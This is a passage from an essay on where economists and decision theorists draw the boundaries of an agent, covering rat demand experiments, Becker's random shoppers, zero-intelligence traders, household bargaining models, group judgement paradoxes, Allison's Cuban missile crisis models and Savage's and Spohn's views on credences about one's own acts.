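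Behavioural economists, who bring findings from psychology into economics, also start from the whole person. Ross sorts the findings they rely on into four groups: people reason badly about probabilities, respond to how options are described, reverse their preferences as a reward gets closer, and care how other people fare. These economists sometimes treat a household as an agent, or divide one person into several selves, but they regard such cases as extensions of the standard one. Ross replies that the findings threaten economic theory only if the theory's standard agent is a person. He would have preferred to call behavioural economics "the psychology of valuation".

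Ross thinks the best argument against his view is that when a household or firm makes inconsistent choices, economists usually model it as several smaller agents, often individual people. He answers that economists don't treat models of individuals as more authoritative than other models that work equally well. This is a persuasive description of their practice. It is less help in judging whether a policy makes anyone better off, and Ross himself holds that welfare is a matter of how particular people fare. A price change could move the joint account to a bundle higher in its preference ranking while leaving Ann worse off.

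### Rats with a budget

The axioms refer only to prices, budgets and purchases, so an experimenter can apply them to any animal that can spend something. The economists John Kagel and Raymond Battalio did this with rats, in a team that included the behaviourist Howard Rachlin, and described the work in *Experimental Studies of Consumer Demand Behavior Using Laboratory Animals* (1975).

Each rat had free food and water, and two levers, one for root beer and one for Collins mix, a soft drink normally used in cocktails. Its income was 300 lever presses a day, after which the lights above the levers went out. At first each press delivered 0.05 ml, so a rat could get 15 ml a day in total. One rat settled at about 11 ml of root beer and 4 ml of Collins mix a day. Another drank almost nothing but root beer.

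The experimenters then doubled the price of root beer and halved the price of Collins mix. They also raised the first rat's income so that it could keep drinking exactly as before, which would now have taken 440 presses for the root beer and 40 for the Collins mix. The rat instead switched to about 8 ml of root beer and 17 ml of Collins mix. At the old prices this would have taken 500 presses, and the rat had only 300 then, so its second choice did not contradict its first, and a utility function could account for both.

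The boundary is sharper here than in Herrnstein's experiments, where the pigeons partly controlled their own rate of reward. The rat could not change how much root beer a press delivered or how many presses it had for the day. Ross would readily count the rat as an agent, since he calls starfish, which have no brains, "perfectly respectable agents" because they respond to changes in what is scarce.

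The newest tests of this kind use language models. Chang, Saito and Zhu (2026), in *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models*, had GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash choose from 8,807 menus drawn from 18 Apple Watches, 2,000 times per menu. A model could pass their test by choosing like a crowd of people with different fixed rankings, so Ann and Bob could pass if they took turns regardless of prices. Both models failed, GPT-6 Luna by a wider margin. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found that most of twelve models ranked investments almost perfectly consistently, but that adding a clearly worse third option changed how strongly they favoured one investment over another. It is also unclear which of a model's answers belong to one agent. Andrews recommends testing a model within one fixed role,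 since its answers in different roles need not agree.

### Shoppers who choose at random

The rat bought less root beer when it became more expensive. In a 1962 article, the economist Gary Becker showed that a budget can produce the same response without a preference. In the article's Spanish translation, *Conducta irracional y teoría económica*, Becker observes that economists had largely stopped arguing about the word "rational" and took it to mean little more than consistently maximising something, such as utility or profit. He asked what would happen to demand if consumers did not consistently maximise anything.

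Suppose many shoppers each have an income of 100 and spend all of it on two goods that each cost 1 per unit. Each shopper is equally likely to pick any point on the budget line. They buy anything from 0 to 100 units of the first good, and 50 on average. If its price doubles, nobody can buy more than 50 units, and the average falls to 25.

Some of that fall occurs because the shoppers are poorer. Becker removed this effect, as Kagel and Battalio later did for their rats, by giving the shoppers enough extra income to afford the old average bundle. Fifty units of each good now cost 100 + 50, so income rises to 150. The shoppers can now buy up to 75 units of the first good, and on average they buy 37.5. The price change has therefore reduced their average purchase by a quarter, even though none of them has any preferences.

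By the same calculation, the direction of the rat's switch is very weak evidence that it had a preference. A rat that divided its presses at random would have averaged 7.5 ml of each drink at the first prices. With 480 presses at the new prices, it would have averaged 6 ml of root beer and 24 ml of Collins mix, so it too would have switched. But it would not have settled on 11 ml of root beer and 4 ml of Collins mix at the first prices, as the real rat did. The evidence of a preference is where the rat settled within its budget and how steadily it stayed there.

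Passing the consistency test can be just as uninformative. On Ann and Bob's two budgets, a random shopper fails only by buying fewer than 1⅔ apples on Monday and fewer than 1⅔ pears on Thursday. Each has a probability of one third, so the shopper passes eight times in nine. A shopper who spends everything cannot fail if their income rises while prices stay the same, because they could not have afforded the new bundle on the old budget. For a pass to be informative, an experimenter needs many budgets that cross one another and some idea of how often random choices would pass. Ivan Moscati and Paola Tubaro's *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory* surveys six experiments that use Becker's random consumers as the alternative to rational ones.

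Becker's crowd also creates a puzzle for Ross's definition of an agent. The random shoppers spend, on average, half their income on each good, whatever the prices. A single shopper who maximised the product of the two quantities would do the same. The crowd's average purchases therefore satisfy the generalised axiom on every budget, even though no member has a utility function. The crowd is an as-if agent, a system whose behaviour fits a model of rational choice, whatever happens inside it. On Ross's definition it seems to be an agent without qualification. Anyone who thinks an agent must want something will see this as a reason to reject the definition.

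The statistician Cosma Shalizi drew a more hostile conclusion in *Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)* (2018). If demand falls with price however people decide, what matters is that they have budgets, and budgets are a fact about institutions. Shalizi argues that this undermines welfare economics, in which economists infer people's well-being from market prices and quantities by assuming that their choices reflect what they value. Becker's result removes one piece of evidence for that assumption, since the demand curve would slope downward either way, but it doesn't show that the assumption is false. Ann may still know exactly what she likes and choose accordingly.

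The economist Israel Kirzner objected that Becker had not got rid of rationality. *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction* (Langlois, 2009) recounts Kirzner's point that Becker's consumers take prices as given. Becker's argument begins after the price has risen and does not explain why it rose. If shoppers who find the shelves empty never offer more, and shopkeepers never notice that they could charge more, it is hard to see why prices would respond to shortages. On this view, Becker removed rationality from the shoppers but still assumed it in their environment, where somebody has to set sensible prices.

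### Traders who choose at random

Three decades later, the economists Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder built a market in which the prices themselves came from random choices. *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (1993) describes computer simulations of a double auction, in which buyers submit bids, sellers submit asking prices, and a trade happens when a bid meets an ask. Each buyer has a private value for a unit of the good, and each seller has a private cost. If a buyer who values a unit at 80 gets it from a seller whose cost is 50, the trade creates a gain of 30, and the price only determines how they share it. Gode and Sunder measured efficiency as the total gain from all trades, as a percentage of the largest possible total.

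Gode and Sunder's "zero-intelligence" traders drew bids and asks at random from a range up to 200, with no memory and no attempt to make a profit. One version had no further limits, while the other had a no-loss rule that stopped buyers from bidding above their values and sellers from asking less than their costs. Gode and Sunder ran both versions in five markets with different values and costs, and had students trade in the same markets for comparison.

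| Traders | Lowest efficiency in the five markets | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, no restriction | 48.8% | 90.0% | 78.3% |
| Random, with the no-loss rule | 97.1% | 99.9% | 98.7% |
| Students | 90.2% | 100% | 97.6% |

The rule works because it allows a trade only if the buyer's value is at least as high as the seller's cost. Without it, a buyer who values a unit at 30 may buy one that cost the seller 90 to supply, which destroys 60 in value. Buyers with high values can also bid higher, so they tend to trade first. Gode and Sunder concluded that the efficiency of a double auction comes largely from its structure, whatever the traders' motives or intelligence.

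In their auction, every trade cancelled all outstanding bids and asks, so the traders had to draw new ones. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior*, a replication, showed that the results depend crucially on this detail of the auction's structure, which earlier readers had missed. Fresh draws give the traders with the most to gain another chance to trade before others take their place. This criticism does not undermine the main idea, but it limits the claim to double auctions run in this way.

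A more damaging objection is that the no-loss rule may belong to the trader rather than the market, since a trader who never knowingly accepts a loss is already acting on a preference. Gode and Sunder called the rule a budget constraint and treated it as discipline that the market imposes. But an ordinary budget limits what a buyer can pay, and a buyer with 200 in cash can bid 150 for something worth 80 to them. To stop that bid, the auctioneer would have to know the buyer's private value, which in a real auction only the buyer knows.

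The simulations show that very little rationality is enough if the no-loss rule belongs to the traders, which is still a striking result, and that none is needed if the rule belongs to the market. The numbers are the same either way, and the disagreement is about where to draw the boundary between trader and market. Real markets have something like a no-loss rule, because traders who keep losing money eventually run out of it, but this happens only after the losses.

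### Where there is little to choose

The philosopher Debra Satz and the political scientist John Ferejohn make this kind of outside pressure central to their account in *Rational Choice and Social Theory* (1994). They hold that rational-choice explanations are most convincing where the environment leaves people little choice. Their main example contrasts firms with consumers. A firm in a competitive market must come close to maximising profit or go out of business, whatever its managers want. A consumer who buys the wrong fruit is disappointed but can shop again the next week. They conclude that economists have a better theory of the firm than of the consumer. They make a similar comparison between political parties, which must win votes to survive, and voters, who face no such pressure.

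On their account, an economist who attributes the goal of profit to a firm infers it from the firm's position in a market and needs no evidence about anyone's state of mind. Ross cites them to support the related point that a large company can follow a profitable strategy that no person or computer in it has worked out, because its circumstances keep it to that strategy. This fits his view that agents need not be organisms. It also means that choice according to a preference explains least where the theory predicts best, since almost any survivor would have acted the same way.

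Becker's result complicates the contrast between firms and consumers, because budgets make consumers predictable too, at least in large numbers. A greengrocer with ten rivals on the same street has to charge roughly what they charge. An economist can predict that price without knowing anything about the greengrocer, and can also predict that a thousand customers will buy fewer apples if the price goes up. But the economist can't predict from Ann's budget alone whether she will spend her £5 mostly on apples or mostly on pears, because it allows both.

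## Households, firms and states treated as one decision-maker

Spending surveys usually record what a household bought, but seldom which member wanted it. Economists have long applied the theory of a single consumer to these records, treating a family of four as one shopper. They also treat firms as single decision-makers, and many political scientists treat governments this way. In each case the modeller draws the agent's boundary around several people, and needs some reason to expect them to choose as consistently as one person would.

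One reason could be that a single member decides. In 1981 Becker modelled families as following the preferences of a dominant member. Samuelson had suggested in 1956 that the members might instead agree on one ranking. But a couple can also pass for one shopper if they agree only on how to divide the money. Ann still wants two pears with every apple and Bob two apples with every pear, and their account failed the consistency test when they took turns. Suppose they instead split each £5 equally. On Monday, with apples at £1 and pears at £2, they buy a total of 1.75 apples and 1.625 pears. On Thursday, with the prices swapped, they buy 1.625 apples and 1.75 pears. Each day's purchases would have cost £5.125 on the other day, which is more than they had, so the purchases no longer contradict each other. With tastes like theirs, equal shares would keep the account consistent at any prices.

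### Whose money it is

The unitary model in economics treats a household as one shopper. A couple, Ann and Bob, chooses the bundle *x* that maximises a single utility function *U*(*x*) among those costing no more than *y*₁ + *y*₂, where *y*₁ is Ann's income and *y*₂ is Bob's. Only the sum of the two incomes matters, so moving £6 a week from Bob's income to Ann's should not change anything they buy. Economists call this prediction income pooling.

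In 1988 the economist Pierre-André Chiappori proposed an alternative, the collective model. It gives Ann and Bob separate utility functions and assumes only that their choices are efficient, meaning that no other arrangement they could afford would make one of them better off without making the other worse off. If each item benefits only the person who consumes it, an efficient couple behaves as if it first divided its income and each partner then spent their own share as well as possible. If Ann's share were spent less well than it could be, she could rearrange that spending and gain at no cost to Bob. Chiappori called the division of income the sharing rule, and it can depend on prices, total income and who receives the income.

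Suppose that apples and pears both cost £1, and that Ann and Bob have £12 a week for fruit and share it equally. Ann's £6 buys two apples and four pears, and Bob's buys four apples and two pears. Then £6 of income moves from Bob to Ann, and the sharing rule passes on half of the change, so she spends £9 and he spends £3. Ann buys three apples and six pears, and Bob buys two apples and one pear. The household now buys five apples and seven pears instead of six of each, although its total income and the prices are the same.

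The collective model also predicts income pooling if the sharing rule ignores who receives the income. Failing the pooling test is therefore evidence that a couple is two decision-makers, but a couple that passes may be either one agent or two people with a settled way of dividing money.

A fair test of whether a couple acts as a single agent needs income that does not come from work. If Ann's wage rises, the couple gives up more income for each hour she spends at home, so they might buy more ready meals even if they do act as a single agent. Pollak observes that economists have therefore given non-labour income more attention than its importance in family budgets would justify.

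### Child benefit

The British government supplied such a test in the late 1970s. Until then, much of its support for children was a tax allowance, which usually raised the father's take-home pay. Between 1977 and 1979 the government replaced the allowance with child benefit, a cash payment to the mother. By 1980 a mother of two received about £500 a year, or roughly 8% of average male earnings.

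*Do Husbands and Wives Pool Their Resources?* (Lundberg, Pollak and Wales, 1997) compared spending before and after the change, using the government's Family Expenditure Survey for 1973–76 and 1980–90. It looked at clothing because this is one of the few purchases in a survey that can be assigned to a man, a woman or a child. If couples pooled their income, the reform should not have changed how they divided their spending on clothes. But spending on women's and children's clothing rose relative to spending on men's.

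A before-and-after comparison is weak because much else changed in those years, including fashion and women's employment. Couples without children offer a check, since the reform did not affect them. The economist Julie Hotchkiss reported in 2005 that their spending had shifted in a similar way, which suggested that child benefit was not the cause. A 2008 analysis used records of individual households and a much wider range of goods. It found that mothers and children had gained at the expense of fathers, and that married couples without children showed no similar shift. This is fairly good evidence against pooling, though the disagreement shows how much the result depends on the comparison group. Economists have also argued that such effects could fade, because couples who marry after a reform can take it into account when they settle the terms of their marriage.

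Evidence for the result comes from Canadian couples without children as well as from British parents. In *Income and Outcomes*, Browning, Bourguignon and colleagues (1994) estimated how much of the Canadian couples' spending went to each partner. The division depended on the partners' relative incomes and ages, and on their lifetime wealth.

### What prices can show

Another test of the unitary model uses prices. Suppose an economist raises the price of apples by a penny, gives a shopper just enough money to stay as well off as before, and records the change in how many pears the shopper buys. The economist then raises the price of pears by a penny instead, compensates the shopper again, and records the change in apples. The two changes are equal for anyone who maximises one utility function, a property called Slutsky symmetry.

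To see why it holds, let *e* be the least money the shopper needs to reach a given level of utility. If apples go up by a penny, *e* goes up by about a penny for every apple in the basket, so the number of apples is the slope of *e* with respect to the apple price. Likewise, the number of pears is the slope with respect to the pear price. The effect of the pear price on the number of apples therefore equals the effect of the apple price on the number of pears, because both are the second derivative of *e* with respect to the two prices, and the order of differentiation doesn't matter.

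In a couple, prices can also affect who gets their way. A higher apple price might make it harder for Ann to manage alone, which would weaken her say over the shopping. In the collective model, the couple maximises *μU*₁ + (1 − *μ*)*U*₂, where *μ* is the weight on Ann's utility. A price change has an ordinary effect, which is symmetric, and an extra effect through *μ*. If purchases of good *i* change by *a*ᵢ when *μ* rises by one point, and *μ* changes by *b*ⱼ points when price *j* rises, the extra effect of price *j* on good *i* is *a*ᵢ × *b*ⱼ. Suppose the couple buys 0.2 more pears when Ann's weight rises by one point, and that a higher apple price lowers her weight by one point while a higher pear price leaves it unchanged. The higher apple price then reduces pear purchases by an extra 0.2, but the higher pear price has no extra effect on apple purchases, so symmetry fails.

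It fails in a particular way, however, because all the extra effects pass through one number, *μ*. In a table of these effects, every row is a multiple of the same row, so the table has rank one. With three decision-makers there would be two independent weights, and the table could have rank two. A researcher with data on at least five goods can therefore ask how many people must have had a say, which the simple consistency test could not show.

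*Efficient Intra-Household Allocations* (Browning and Chiappori, 1998) examined pooling and symmetry together, using a series of Canadian surveys of household spending. The data for people living alone were compatible with symmetry. The data for couples were not, but their departures from symmetry were compatible with the rank-one pattern. If a poor choice of equations or careless record-keeping had caused the failure among couples, single people should probably have failed the same kind of test too. However, a test can fail to detect an asymmetry that exists, so the results for single people do not prove that each of them has one stable set of preferences.

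Prices often vary too little for a test of this kind. Bourguignon, Browning and Chiappori (2006), in *Efficient Intra-household Allocations and Distribution Factors*, worked out what researchers can test without price variation, using circumstances that affect the couple's balance of power but not its tastes or total income. If two such circumstances act only through the sharing rule, the ratio of their effects must be the same for every good. For example, if moving some income to Ann adds two pears and removes two apples, another change in her favour that adds one pear should also remove one apple.

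Not every household meets even the collective model's standard of efficiency. The economist Christopher Udry found that families in Burkina Faso used less labour and fertiliser on plots that women farmed than on similar plots that men farmed. A family could have grown more food and left everyone better off by moving some of these inputs to the women's plots. Such a household does not act as one agent, or even as two who use their shared resources efficiently.

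In *The Economics of the Family*, Browning, Chiappori and Weiss (2010) mention a reason of principle for preferring models with several decision-makers: the unitary model departs from methodological individualism, the rule that social outcomes should be explained by individual choices. Ross would reject this reason, since he holds that economic agents need not be people, but he would have to accept the evidence that the couples in these tests do not behave like a household with one utility function.

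### Three people vote on fruit

Efficiency doesn't specify how people reach a decision, and some methods make a group inconsistent even when every member is consistent. Suppose Ann's sister Carol moves in, and the three of them vote on which fruit to buy.

| | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Apples | Pears | Plums |
| Bob | Pears | Plums | Apples |
| Carol | Plums | Apples | Pears |

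A household of three, Ann, Bob and Carol, chooses fruit by majority vote. Ann and Carol prefer apples to pears and outvote Bob. Ann and Bob prefer pears to plums and outvote Carol. Bob and Carol prefer plums to apples and outvote Ann. The household's preferences therefore run in a circle, a possibility the Marquis de Condorcet noticed in the eighteenth century. No utility function can represent them, because it would have to give apples a higher number than pears, pears a higher number than plums, and plums a higher number than apples.

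The household will still buy something. If it votes on two fruits and then puts the winner against the third, the fruit left out of the first vote always wins. If Ann sets the order, she can get apples by starting with pears and plums. An observer who sees only the shopping might conclude that the household likes apples best, even though it bought them because Ann set the order of the votes.

Changing the voting rule does not remove the problem. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, only a dictatorship meets three conditions: it produces a consistent ranking whatever the members' rankings are, respects unanimous preferences, and compares any two options using only the members' rankings of those two. A group can avoid this result by giving up one of the conditions. For instance, majority voting never produces a cycle if it only has to work for members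 whose tastes are similar enough.

### When the group has to overrule its members

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit found a similar problem with judgements, and based a theory of group agents on it in *Group Agency* (2011). Suppose the household is considering buying a cottage, and all three members agree that they should buy it if and only if the roof is sound and they can afford it.

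| | Is the roof sound? | Can we afford it? | Should we buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bob | Yes | No | No |
| Carol | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each person's views are consistent, but a majority accepts each of the two conditions for buying the cottage and a majority rejects the purchase. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that changing the majority threshold does not solve this problem. No procedure can guarantee complete and consistent group judgements if it accepts any consistent views the members may have, treats the members equally, and settles every question in the same way from their views on that question alone.

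To be consistent, a group therefore has to let some of its judgements differ from its members' judgements. It could vote only on the roof and the money, and derive the rest from those answers. This household would then buy the cottage, even though two of its three members think it should not. The group could also take a provisional vote on each question, check the result against its earlier decisions, and revise one or the other if they conflict.

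For List and Pettit, an agent represents how things are, has goals for how they should be, and can act on the two together. A group can do all of this if its procedures keep its judgements and goals consistent over time. The members and their procedures determine everything the group does, so no extra force is needed. But nobody could work out the household's view on the cottage from its members' views on the cottage. To explain the purchase to the estate agent, Ann would have to give the household's reasons, which in this case only she holds in full.

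An individualist could reply that the household is still just three people following a rule. Bob might support this view by voting that the roof is unsound, which he does not believe, to block a purchase he opposes. List and Pettit can grant that such manipulation happens and still hold that the household's reasons help to predict what the household will do. A seller who knows that the household sticks to its answers about roofs and money can predict whether it will buy without knowing how each member voted on the purchase.

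List and Pettit's standard differs from Ross's. A couple who always split their money equally could satisfy every economic test yet have no way to notice or repair a contradiction. On List and Pettit's account, the couple would need some practice of making decisions together to count as an agent.

### One consumer for a whole economy

Macroeconomists often extend the unitary model to a whole country and let a single "representative agent" make the choices of all its consumers. The practice spread after 1976, when the economist Robert Lucas argued that forecasts from past data would mislead governments because people change their behaviour when policy changes. Lucas wanted models to start from people's decisions, and one decision-maker was much easier to analyse than millions.

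Treating many firms as one can be exact. If every firm takes prices as given and maximises its own profit, together they maximise total profit, so a single firm with all their factories would choose the same total output at those prices. The owners' tastes need not matter. Ann and Bob can disagree about fruit and still both want their greengrocer's shop to make more money, as long as the shop's decisions do not change the prices they pay.

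Consumers do not add up in this way, because a price change can move income from one to another. Suppose Bob owns six apples, Ann owns six pears, and they trade. When both fruits cost £1, they want six apples and six pears between them, which is exactly what they have. If the price of apples doubles, Bob becomes richer, and he likes apples more than Ann does. He now wants 4.8 apples and Ann wants 1.5, so their combined demand for apples rises to 6.3 despite the higher price. They also want 5.4 pears. This new combination would have cost £11.70 at the old prices, when they had £12 and chose six of each. At the new prices they could still afford six of each but chose the new combination. Ann and Bob are each consistent, but no single shopper with stable preferences could have made both combined choices.

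In the early 1970s the economists Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved that consumers who each maximise a utility function can together produce almost any pattern of total demand, as long as no price is close to zero and there are at least as many consumers as goods. Total demand must still be continuous, depend only on relative prices, and balance, meaning that the value of what people want to buy equals the value of what they have to sell. But it need not resemble the demand of a single rational consumer, so an economist can't justify a representative agent by pointing out that everyone in the economy is rational.

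Whether one consumer can stand for a whole population depends on how people differ. The economist Terence Gorman showed in 1953 that a representative consumer exists for every distribution of income only if an extra pound would change purchases in the same way whoever received it. This is the income-pooling condition applied to a whole country, and it fails because rich and poor households spend an extra pound differently. In a 1992 article, Alan Kirman gave an example in which the representative agent prefers the opposite of what every individual it represents prefers, so a policy chosen to suit the agent could leave everybody worse off. He concluded that the representative agent "deserves a decent burial". Many macroeconomists have since turned to models with several kinds of household.

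The theorem shows that a group of rational consumers can behave unlike any single rational consumer, though real economies may be better behaved. This is the reverse of Becker's result that a group of shoppers choosing at random can look like one rational consumer.

### Who blockaded Cuba?

In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba, and President John F. Kennedy responded with a naval blockade. Allison (1968), in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, explained these events using three models of who had acted. He compared foreign policy to a game of chess that an observer follows on a screen. The observer at first assumes that each side has one player, but after several games might infer from the moves that several people control the pieces, or that each group of pieces follows its own routine.

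Graham Allison's first model of the Cuban missile crisis, the rational actor, treats a government as one agent with one set of goals and one estimate of what each option would bring. It explains the American blockade by ruling out the alternatives. Doing nothing would have made American warnings worthless, diplomacy would have given the Soviet Union time to finish the missiles, and an air strike would have killed Russians and invited retaliation. A blockade was firm without being violent, and left the next move to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. Analysts also used this reasoning to infer goals from actions, arguing that the Soviet Union could not have wanted only to defend Cuba, because fewer and cheaper missiles would have been enough for that.

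In the pattern of inference Allison described, if a nation did something, it must have had an aim that the act served best. This has the same weakness as inferring a preference from a single purchase, because some aim would fit almost any act.

The organisational model replaces the single agent with large government departments, and explains what they do by their existing routines. The decision to send a plane over western Cuba came on 4 October, but the successful flight took place on the 14th, partly because the Air Force and the CIA spent days arguing over who should fly it. A single rational actor facing a nuclear threat would have no reason for such a delay. Routine also limited the options. Kennedy and most of his advisers at first wanted a small, precise air strike, but the Air Force started from an existing plan for a much larger attack and produced one that required at least 500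 sorties. Its planners thought they had to bomb widely because their manuals classed the missiles as "mobile", although moving them would have taken six days.

The third model, bureaucratic politics, treats the decision as the result of bargaining among officials with different jobs and concerns. Kennedy had publicly promised to act if offensive missiles appeared in Cuba, so he could hardly do nothing. The defense secretary, Robert McNamara, first argued that the missiles made little military difference, then supported the blockade once he saw that the president wanted a strong response. The president's brother Robert opposed a surprise attack on moral grounds. On this account, the blockade won because the advisers Kennedy trusted most came to support it, and it might have lost if one of them had disagreed.

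The boundary between agent and environment falls in a different place in each model. In the rational-actor model, the Navy is part of the agent, so its actions count as actions of the United States. In the organisational model, a president has to accept the Navy's routines as part of the environment. Allison gives the example of Tsar Nicholas of Russia, who in 1914 could order only full mobilisation or none because his army had no procedure for partial mobilisation. In the bureaucratic model, each official's environment includes all the other officials.

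Some of Allison's facts have turned out to be wrong. He described Soviet ships stopping at the blockade line on the morning of 24 October, when Secretary of State Dean Rusk said the other side had just blinked. According to the National Security Archive's *The Soviet Plan to Destroy Guantanamo* (2008), a later reconstruction by the Navy and the CIA showed that the ships had turned round more than a day earlier. American intelligence had received inconclusive reports of this during the night. The correction still supports Allison's broader point that leaders see only what their organisations have managed to process.

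Critics objected more to the comparison of the models than to the history. In *Are Bureaucracies Important?* (1972), the political scientist Stephen Krasner argued that a president chooses the senior officials and decides which of them to listen to, so much of what looks like bargaining reflects the president's own values. He also worried that leaders could use the bureaucratic model as an excuse, since voters cannot hold anyone responsible for a decision that nobody made.

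*Rethinking Allison's Models* (Bendor and Hammond, 1992) argued that Allison had criticised an unusually weak version of the rational-actor model. The actor in his version tends to have one goal at a time, although a government could want both to defend Cuba and to correct the nuclear balance. This actor also ignores the distant future and has no doubts about what its opponent wants. Above all, it does not work out how the opponent will respond. In one situation the paper described, the United States wants to inspect Cuba closely only if missiles are coming, and the Soviet Union wants to send them only if inspection is lax. Each side can exploit the other's choice if it is predictable, so both do best to be unpredictable. A puzzling or unlucky move is therefore not evidence that the government was divided.

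Bendor and Hammond also distinguished the number of decision-makers from whether their goals conflict, which Allison's contrast between one actor and many does not. People with identical goals can still fail to coordinate if they know different things, so poor coordination does not show that officials disagreed. A rational unitary government must at least have consistent preferences, whereas a committee may vote for A over B, B over C, and C over A. This requirement gives the rational-actor model some content, though Bendor and Hammond note that consistency alone is far from enough to predict a policy. Hoyt (2000) places the second edition of Allison's book on the Cuban missile crisis, written with Philip Zelikow, after such critiques.

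Treating each government as a single rational actor still explains only part of the crisis. A better model of this kind could account for the choice of a blockade, but the ten-day delay would be hard to explain, because it makes sense only when the Air Force and the CIA are treated as separate actors. One agent on each side may be enough to explain why the United States did not simply ignore the missiles.

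### Counting Ann and Bob

An economist with Ann and Bob's bank records would count them as one agent if their purchases depend only on their total income and respond symmetrically to prices, and as two if either condition fails. Most economists would expect two, given the evidence from Britain and Canada. An economist could test this by observing what the couple buys after a payment of £20 a week moves from Bob's name to Ann's. If they start to buy more pears, two people have a say in the shopping. If nothing changes, they may share one set of preferences, or they may still want different fruit but keep to an old agreement to split everything equally.

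## Decision theory: are the agent's own acts part of its world?

Ann has a credence that it will rain, and she may have one that Bob will buy pears. It is less obvious that she can have one about her own act while she is still deciding what to do. In Savage's model she cannot, because an agent has credences only about things outside its control. The American philosopher Richard Jeffrey later built a model in which an agent has beliefs about its own acts just as it has beliefs about the weather. The choice between the models matters most when somebody else can predict what the agent will do.

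### An alarm clock in Savage's model

In Savage's model, the expected utility of an act *f*, which has the consequence *f*(*s*) in state *s*, is

EU(*f*) = Σ *P*(*s*) × *u*(*f*(*s*)),

where *P*(*s*) is the agent's credence in state *s*, *u* is its utility function, and the sum runs over all the states. The same credences *P*(*s*) appear in the calculation for every act. The formula therefore works only if the choice of act makes no difference to which state obtains, an assumption known as act-state independence. This is where the boundary lies in Savage's model: anything the agent can influence has to appear as a consequence, never as a state.

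A modeller who ignores this can give bad advice. Suppose Ann has an early train and is deciding whether to set her alarm. Catching the train has a utility of 10 for her, missing it has a utility of 0, and the noise of the alarm subtracts 1. A careless modeller might treat catching and missing the train as the two states.

| | Catches the train | Misses the train |
|---|---|---|
| Sets the alarm | 9 | −1 |
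| Leaves it off | 10 | 0 |

Leaving the alarm off is better by 1 in each column, so it has the higher expected utility whatever credences Ann gives the two columns. But her chance of catching the train is 0.9 with the alarm and 0.1 without it.

The modeller can repair this by choosing states that describe how catching the train depends on the alarm.

| State | Credence | Sets the alarm | Leaves it off |
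|---|---|---|---|
| Ann will wake in time anyway | 0.1 | 9 | 10 |
| She will wake only if the alarm rings | 0.8 | 9 | 0 |
| She will sleep through everything | 0.1 | −1 | 0 |

Setting the alarm does not change what kind of sleeper Ann is tonight, so the states are now independent of her acts. The expected utilities are 8 for setting the alarm and 1 for leaving it off. The decision theorist Peter Fishburn showed that a modeller can always construct such states. In *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model* (1977), the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn called the construction unnatural because each state becomes a set of claims about what would happen if the agent did one thing or another.

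Savage used a similar device. For the case where the husband making the omelette does not know whether one rotten egg would spoil the other five, Savage uses four states instead of two, one for each combination of whether the egg is rotten and whether a rotten egg would spoil the rest. But Spohn reports that Savage later questioned whether it was good, or even possible, to insist that "acts are without influence on events and events without influence on well-being".

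### Thirty-six ways to make an omelette

Savage wanted to derive an agent's credences and utilities from its preferences among acts. To do this, he needed the agent to rank many more acts than it really has available. In the simplest version of the theory, the agent ranks every possible function from states to consequences (Elliott 2017, *Probabilism, Representation Theorems, and Whether Deliberation Crowds Out Prediction*).

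The omelette example has two states and six consequences, so there are 6 × 6 = 36 such functions. The husband can perform three of them. One of the other 33 produces a perfect six-egg omelette if the sixth egg is rotten, and destroys five good eggs if it is fresh. He knows that nothing he could do in the kitchen would have those results, yet the theory requires him to rank this act. An agent may also have to rank an act that starts a nuclear war if it rains and prevents one if it stays dry.

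Nobody can actually offer the husband the impossible option. He could perhaps imagine having it, but then his preference would rest on his answer to a hypothetical question, and Savage wanted it to rest on his decisions.

The model also leaves out beliefs that people obviously have. Savage's agent has credences only in states and sets of states. Elliott points out that if states leave open whether he will eat dinner tomorrow, because that depends partly on what he does, then no set of states is equivalent to the proposition that he will. Savage's model therefore assigns him no credence in that proposition, although he is quite confident that it is true.

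### No probabilities for acts

Spohn thought such credences should be left out. He proposed the principle that a decision model must contain no probabilities for the agent's acts, apart from trivial ones, such as the probability of 1 that Ann sets the alarm given that she sets it.

When Spohn called acts completely under the agent's control, he meant control relative to a model. Walking across town is not completely under anyone's control, since a road may be closed, but a modeller can still treat the walk as an act by leaving such obstacles out of the model. If the modeller includes the individual steps, the agent may be uncertain whether they will get her across town, and the walk can no longer be an act. The same walk can therefore fall on either side of the agent-environment boundary, depending on the model.

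Spohn's main reason was that such probabilities play no part in the decision. Ann compares what would happen if she set the alarm with what would happen if she didn't, and picks the option she likes better, however likely she was to pick it. People do say things like "I probably won't wear shorts outdoors next winter", but Spohn read this as a prediction about circumstances. The speaker doubts that a winter day will be warm enough for shorts, or that anyone will offer 1,000 marks for wearing them.

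The principle also excludes credences in anything that depends on an act. Let *H* be the act of setting the alarm and *A* the event of catching the train. The probability rules require that

*P*(*A*) = *P*(*H*) × *P*(*A*|*H*) + (1 − *P*(*H*)) × *P*(*A*|not-*H*),

where *P*(*A*|*H*) is the credence in *A* on the supposition that *H* is true. Solving for *P*(*H*) gives

*P*(*H*) = [*P*(*A*) − *P*(*A*|not-*H*)] ÷ [*P*(*A*|*H*) − *P*(*A*|not-*H*)].

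Suppose Ann's credence in catching the train is 0.5 overall, 0.9 if she sets the alarm and 0.1 if she doesn't. Then her credence that she will set it must be (0.5 − 0.1) ÷ (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.5. If her overall credence were 0.74, it would be 0.8. A model that includes her overall credence and the two conditional ones therefore determines her credence in her own act, even if the modeller leaves it out.

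Spohn's preferred model, which came from Fishburn, keeps the two conditional credences and drops the overall one. Ann can still work out that setting the alarm is worth 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × (−1) = 8 and that leaving it off is worth 0.1 × 10 = 1. But she has no view on whether she will catch the train until she has decided about the alarm.

### Jeffrey's single list

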